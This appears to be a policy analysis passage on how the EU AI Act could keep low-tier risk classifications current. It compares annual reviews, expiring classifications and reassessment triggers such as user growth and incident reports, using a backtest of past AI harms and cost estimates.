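In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that practise "planned adaptation", which means that they commit in advance to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to collect new evidence for that re-evaluation. Of the 32 initiatives they found that seemed to promise something similar, only five met the definition. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any agency had kept one.

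Some agencies changed rules without studying how the old ones had worked. The highway safety agency was among those that studied their rules without changing them. It published a series of reports on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the reports to adjust a rule. The survey was informal, and the researchers say further investigation might turn up more successes.

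Air-quality regulation is the closest of the five successes to the AI Act's annual review. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its standards for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a change. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on fine particles, timed to inform later reviews. The agency first regulated visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. It has tightened some standards and relaxed others.

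The EPA has seldom met its review deadlines, though. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that the agency had reviewed only one of the six standards by the 1980 deadline and finished two others four years late. According to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), the reviews still run late, and citizens often sue to force the agency to start one. The EPA's own Office of Inspector General (2022) found that 93 reviews of rules on toxic air pollutants were overdue in November 2021, almost half of them by more than five years.

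British departments must review many regulations within five years. They completed 72% of these reviews on time between 2016 and 2018 but under 40% in the next two years, partly because of the pandemic, according to *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021) by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent UK watchdog. The RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) counted 47 overdue reviews in May 2026, four of them at the department responsible for AI policy.

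*Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (2023), a paper by the Social Market Foundation think tank, explains that reviews bring ministers little political benefit and may expose past mistakes. British departments face no penalty for skipping one. In Australia, where the government publicly names ministers whose reviews are late, departments complete nearly 100% on time, according to the paper. The comparison is not controlled, but naming late ministers would be easy to try.

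### What an annual review means at the current pace

Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes half the time. If the trend held, the growth between two reviews would be:

growth = 2^(months between reviews ÷ 3.6)

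The table compares that pace with a doubling every 6.5 months, the middle of the long-run range that METR (2026) gave in January.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 13-fold |
| 4 years | 10,000-fold | 170-fold |

At the faster pace, time horizons would grow about tenfold in the year between the European Commission's reviews of the AI Act's lists, and about 10,000-fold in the four years between its reviews of the areas in Annex III.

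Old evidence makes the effective gap longer. The newest incidents in the Commission's first review were almost a year old at publication. If the delay were the same every year, each report's newest evidence would be almost two years old when the next report came out, which corresponds to nearly 100-fold growth. Fresher data would therefore help about as much as more frequent reviews.

The four-year figure is not a realistic forecast. The best public models have reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and multiplying that by 10,000 gives roughly 140 years of full-time work. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. A doubling time 10% longer or shorter would change the annual figure to 8 or 13, and the four-year figure to about 4,500 or 29,000. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend and found that the doubling time moved by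 less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons of individual models were much less certain.

A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Results on test tasks may also overstate what models do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the lengths of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

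More importantly, a time horizon measures ability rather than risk, so it doesn't account for how many people use a system, what they use it for or how badly a mistake would hurt them. Ability also varies greatly between kinds of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. A tenfold increase in time horizon could make a general chatbot much more dangerous without changing the risk from a spam filter. A regulator can use the calculation to work out how quickly an old assessment of a general model's ability becomes useless, but not how often risk tiers need to change.

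### Letting a low tier expire

Regulators could let a low-tier classification expire after a set period unless it is renewed, instead of relying on scheduled reviews. If a regulator misses a scheduled review, the system stays in the bottom tier, whereas an expired classification would move it up. Providers that wanted to keep a system in the bottom tier would therefore have a reason to collect evidence, as makers of novel medical devices do.

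*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk systems that would be valid only while their conditions held. Regulators could suspend or withdraw a certificate after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope or a change in their own thresholds. They would publish each withdrawal in a log that insurers and operators could check.

If expiry applied to every minimal-risk system, even spam filters across Europe would need their paperwork renewed. None of the five programmes in McCray and colleagues' survey depends on a rule lapsing, so they offer no evidence that expiry works. The EU has repeatedly extended deadlines for medical software, which suggests that expiry dates might also be postponed if assessors could not handle the work.

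### Changes in the product

Rules could require a provider to request a new assessment when its product gains a new function, a new purpose or a certain number of users. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose reassessing robots and AI agents after major software updates, after an initial period of use such as 12 months, and when users or others report that people's relationships with the system have changed significantly. They also propose rules for reclassification, including notice to the provider and a grace period.

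One of the paper's examples is a home robot bought for cleaning that becomes an older person's main companion, although its specifications never change. A review triggered by updates would miss this change, but a relative's report might catch it. The paper's own scheme seems to rate recommenders too low, placing them in the lowest category, for systems with bounded effects. The experiments on X make that rating hard to defend.

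Companies usually decide for themselves whether a change is big enough to report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a company can call each of many small changes immaterial even though together they transform the system. Suppose a law requires a review after any update that raises a test score by at least 10%. Ten updates of 7% each would almost double the score without triggering a review. If the law required comparing each version with the last assessed version, the second update would trigger one.

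A user threshold that triggers a review is harder to argue about. The Digital Services Act already makes most online platforms publish their EU user numbers every six months. But a company could split one popular product into several smaller apps to stay under the threshold, so the law would have to count similar products from the same provider together.

### Reports of harm

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to every civil aviation accident, keeps a database that can reveal patterns, and studies near misses. Congress made the board independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. The board cannot change rules itself, but according to McCray and colleagues, it has made well over 10,000 recommendations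 on all kinds of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them.

Reporting has worked less well for drugs than for aircraft. A busy doctor has to suspect that the drug caused the problem, doubt a treatment they chose, and find time to file a report. AI is more like drugs in this respect, because a wrongly rejected job application is less obvious than a plane crash.

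Someone must also use the reports to update the risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the technology company G42 a low mark on this point. G42 reviews its framework regularly but has no defined way to update its risk modelling with risks it discovers after release.

A report of harm comes too late to prevent the harm it describes, but it is still useful if the first cases are small or rare and the main harm comes later.

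### Capability tests and forecasts

Capability tests can reveal a change before anyone is hurt, but only if somebody has written a test for the relevant ability. Laboratories have tests for whether a model can help with biological weapons, but in 2022 there was no comparable standard test for whether a lonely teenager would become dependent on a chatbot.

Forecasting means writing down, when a system is classified, what else people might plausibly do with it and what early sign would show that they had begun. Paz suggests simulating how companies and users would respond to a rule before adopting it. He values these simulations for revealing unintended consequences, not for accurate prediction. That limit is sensible, since forecasts of the number of large models have had wide ranges.

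### How the triggers would have done

A rough backtest can show which triggers would have given useful warning in five earlier cases. It assumes that each trigger was already in force and that officials reviewed every type of system each January. A one-year expiry period would end on the same dates as those reviews.

Each column starts with a date for the main harm. These dates are debatable, because nobody has shown that ranking caused the violence in Myanmar or that a chatbot caused the death of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old in Florida. Game-playing methods caused no recorded harm, so their column starts with the date DARPA announced the first dogfight tests in the air between an AI-flown jet and a human pilot.

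Answers marked "inferred" depend on an estimated date, or on a review, test or forecast that nobody carried out. For the other answers, the triggering event is on record. We can also only infer whether a regulator would have acted on any of these warnings.

| Trigger | Recommenders | Filters | Game methods | Companion chatbots | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm or event | Violence in Myanmar, August 2017 | Deleted war footage, August 2017 | AI dogfight tests, April 2024 | Death in Florida, February 2024 | Grok images, December 2025 |
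| Annual review or expiry | January 2017, with little evidence about ranking (inferred) | None in time, because the new software arrived after January (inferred) | January 2021 (inferred) | January 2024 (inferred) | January 2020 (inferred) |
| New function or purpose | About 2009, too early to help (inferred) | 2017, weeks or months before | None, because the agents were new systems | None for Character.AI, which offered characters from the start | December 2025, days before |
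| Number of users | Before 2017, if counted by country (inferred) | By 2013, too early to help | None | 2023, at a limit of one million (inferred) | None for small apps (inferred) |
| Incident reports | July 2014 | August 2017, at the same time as the harm | None | March 2023 | 2019 |
| Capability test | No suitable test (inferred) | 2017, if the test included war footage (inferred) | August 2020 | 2022, if testers posed as distressed users (inferred) | December 2025, before release (inferred) |
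| Forecast of uses | Unclear (inferred) | By 2017 (inferred) | January 2017 | Before 2022 (inferred) | 2019 |

Incident reports gave the most useful warning in three of the four civilian cases. Two people died in riots in Mandalay, Myanmar, in July 2014, after a false rape accusation spread on Facebook. The Belgian report about the Eliza chatbot appeared eleven months before the death in Florida, and researchers counted thousands of sexual deepfakes six years before the Grok scandal. None of these reports established what had caused the harm, so a regulator would have had to investigate before changing an application's risk tier.

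The transfer of game-playing methods to military use needed a different kind of warning, because nobody had been hurt, no existing product had changed, and few people used the agents. Reviewers would have anticipated it only if they had watched test results, listed possible military uses, or looked beyond games in a January review.

A trigger can also prompt a review too early. YouTube had more than a billion users by 2013, but a review that year could not have examined the filtering software the company introduced in 2017. A review that is triggered only once therefore needs to be repeated, for example each time the number of users grows tenfold.

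The actual record for nudification tools is worse than the table implies, because the Commission's first annual review was late and came out after the Grok scandal. The backtest was also done in hindsight, when it is easy to pick out one Belgian newspaper story as a warning.

### How many harmless systems would each trigger flag?

The Commission's first review covered 3,791 incidents, or about 220 a month. Checking each one separately would have cost $69 million at about $18,200 per check, which is what FDA's lighter device review cost in 2005. A first look at an AI product would probably cost less. Checking only the fewer than 380 incidents that fell within a listed area but not clearly within a listed use would have cost under $7 million at the same rate. Almost all of these checks would have left the tiers unchanged, since the review led to no changes in Annex III.

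In the US inventories, about 1% of the federal uses without a raised risk label gained one the next year. Reviewing every use without the label would therefore have meant about 100 reviews, or $1.8 million, for each one that gained it. This estimate is very uncertain because the test for the label changed between the two years.

No data exists for comparing all the triggers, so the next table uses the earlier invented example of 10,000 minimal-risk systems, 50 of which later cause serious harm. The number of systems each trigger flags is also invented, based on assumptions such as 60% of harmless systems gaining a function in a year and 2% attracting credible reports of harm. The cost is $18,200 for each system flagged.

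| Trigger | Data the regulator needs | Harmless systems flagged | Harmful systems flagged | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review or expiry | A register of every system | 9,950 | 50 | $182 million |
| New function or purpose | Change logs from providers | 5,970 | 40 | $109 million |
| Forecast of uses | A list of plausible uses and sales data | 1,990 | 35 | $37 million |
| Fast growth in users | User numbers over time | 995 | 40 | $19 million |
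| Capability test | Access to each new version | 498 | 15 | $9 million |
| Credible incident reports | Reports and staff to verify them | 199 | 30 | $4 million |

Different assumptions could change the order, but most alarms would probably still be false. A trigger that caught 40 of the 50 harmful systems would have to flag fewer than 0.4% of the harmless ones for most of its alarms to be right.

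The first response to an alarm therefore has to be cheap. If every fast-growing system had to meet the full high-risk requirements, at the same hypothetical cost of €500,000 each as before, providers would spend almost €500 million on the harmless ones alone.

Combining triggers reduces the cost. Suppose growth and incident reports are independent of each other:

| Rule | Harmless systems flagged | Harmful systems flagged |
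|---|---|---|
| Fast growth or credible reports | 1,174 | 46 |
| Fast growth and credible reports | 20 | 24 |

Requiring both triggers would make more than half of the alarms correct but would miss 26 harmful systems. Accepting either would miss only four but would raise more than a thousand false alarms. A regulator could take a quick look at systems that meet the looser rule and order a full review of those that meet the stricter one. In practice, the two triggers are not independent, because popular products attract more complaints. The regulator should therefore judge the number of complaints relative to the number of users, except when the harm is very severe.

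### A combination that fits the evidence

The evidence favours using incident reports and user numbers to choose which systems to examine, with a dated review as a backstop. For the EU, it could work as follows:

1. When a provider or regulator puts a system in the bottom tier, it writes down the most likely other uses and a sign to watch for.
2. Providers with more than a million users send a one-page return every year that lists user numbers, main uses and functions added since the last assessment.
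3. An independent office collects incidents and near misses, takes a quick look when users grow fast or credible reports arrive, and orders a full review when both happen or when the possible harm is severe.
4. For general-purpose models, a capability test result can also start a full review.
5. The office publishes its findings, and the Commission must reply with reasons within three months.
6. The annual review covers everything else, using evidence no more than three months old.

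The office's independence matters because an official who wrote a rule may not want to find fault with it. All five programmes in McCray and colleagues' survey separate the people who reassess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. The survey did not check how many failed programmes did the same, so this evidence is only suggestive. The scientific panel that already alerts the Commission about general-purpose models could do some of this work, but it would need investigators and a legal right to demand data, which would probably require new legislation.

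This combination would have given early warning about companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and possibly about Facebook in Myanmar. It would have helped little with war footage, because the software and the harm appeared within months of each other. The written forecasts might have revealed the military use of game-playing methods, but the office could only have told defence officials, since military AI is outside the Act.

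### Burden, gaming and reviews that change nothing

Even a one-page return is a burden for two students whose free app suddenly becomes popular. A threshold of one million users spares most small providers, and a grace period would help the rest. Uncertainty may be a bigger burden than paperwork. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a badly designed rule to one that keeps changing, because a change can ruin a business plan. They also ask whether it is fair to require compliance with a rule that may soon be softened. These concerns are a good reason to separate the review from the duties, so that reviews can be frequent while new duties start on a date known well in advance.

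Companies will also adapt to whatever the regulator measures. Paz expects them to design products around regulatory categories, which can push harm to places fewer people are watching. A provider could split an app, describe a new function as a minor improvement or make its complaint form hard to find. Competitors could file exaggerated reports about each other. Random checks would help catch providers that misreport their numbers. If one in ten did so, a sample of 50 would probably include about five. Random checks would be much less useful for finding rare harmful systems that no trigger had flagged.

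A review can also identify a problem without leading to any change. RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) says that British reviews often find a regulation working less well than it should, "and yet nothing changes". The Commission likewise described the risks of companion chatbots in its review and put them on a monitoring list. Lawsuits have forced the EPA to start overdue reviews, but a duty to review a rule doesn't oblige the agency to change it.

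A public reply with reasons would make inaction more embarrassing, as naming late ministers seems to do in Australia. Legislators could go further and attach a small automatic consequence. If the Commission missed its three-month deadline, the provider would have to report incidents and give users a way to complain until the Commission decided. This would keep the main advantage of expiry, which is that inaction no longer preserves the status quo, but apply it only to systems that have already had a full review. In the invented example, even if the Commission missed every deadline, the consequence would affect at most 44 systems a year selected by the stricter rule, plus any that the office reviewed because of severe harm or a capability test, compared with 10,000 under general expiry.
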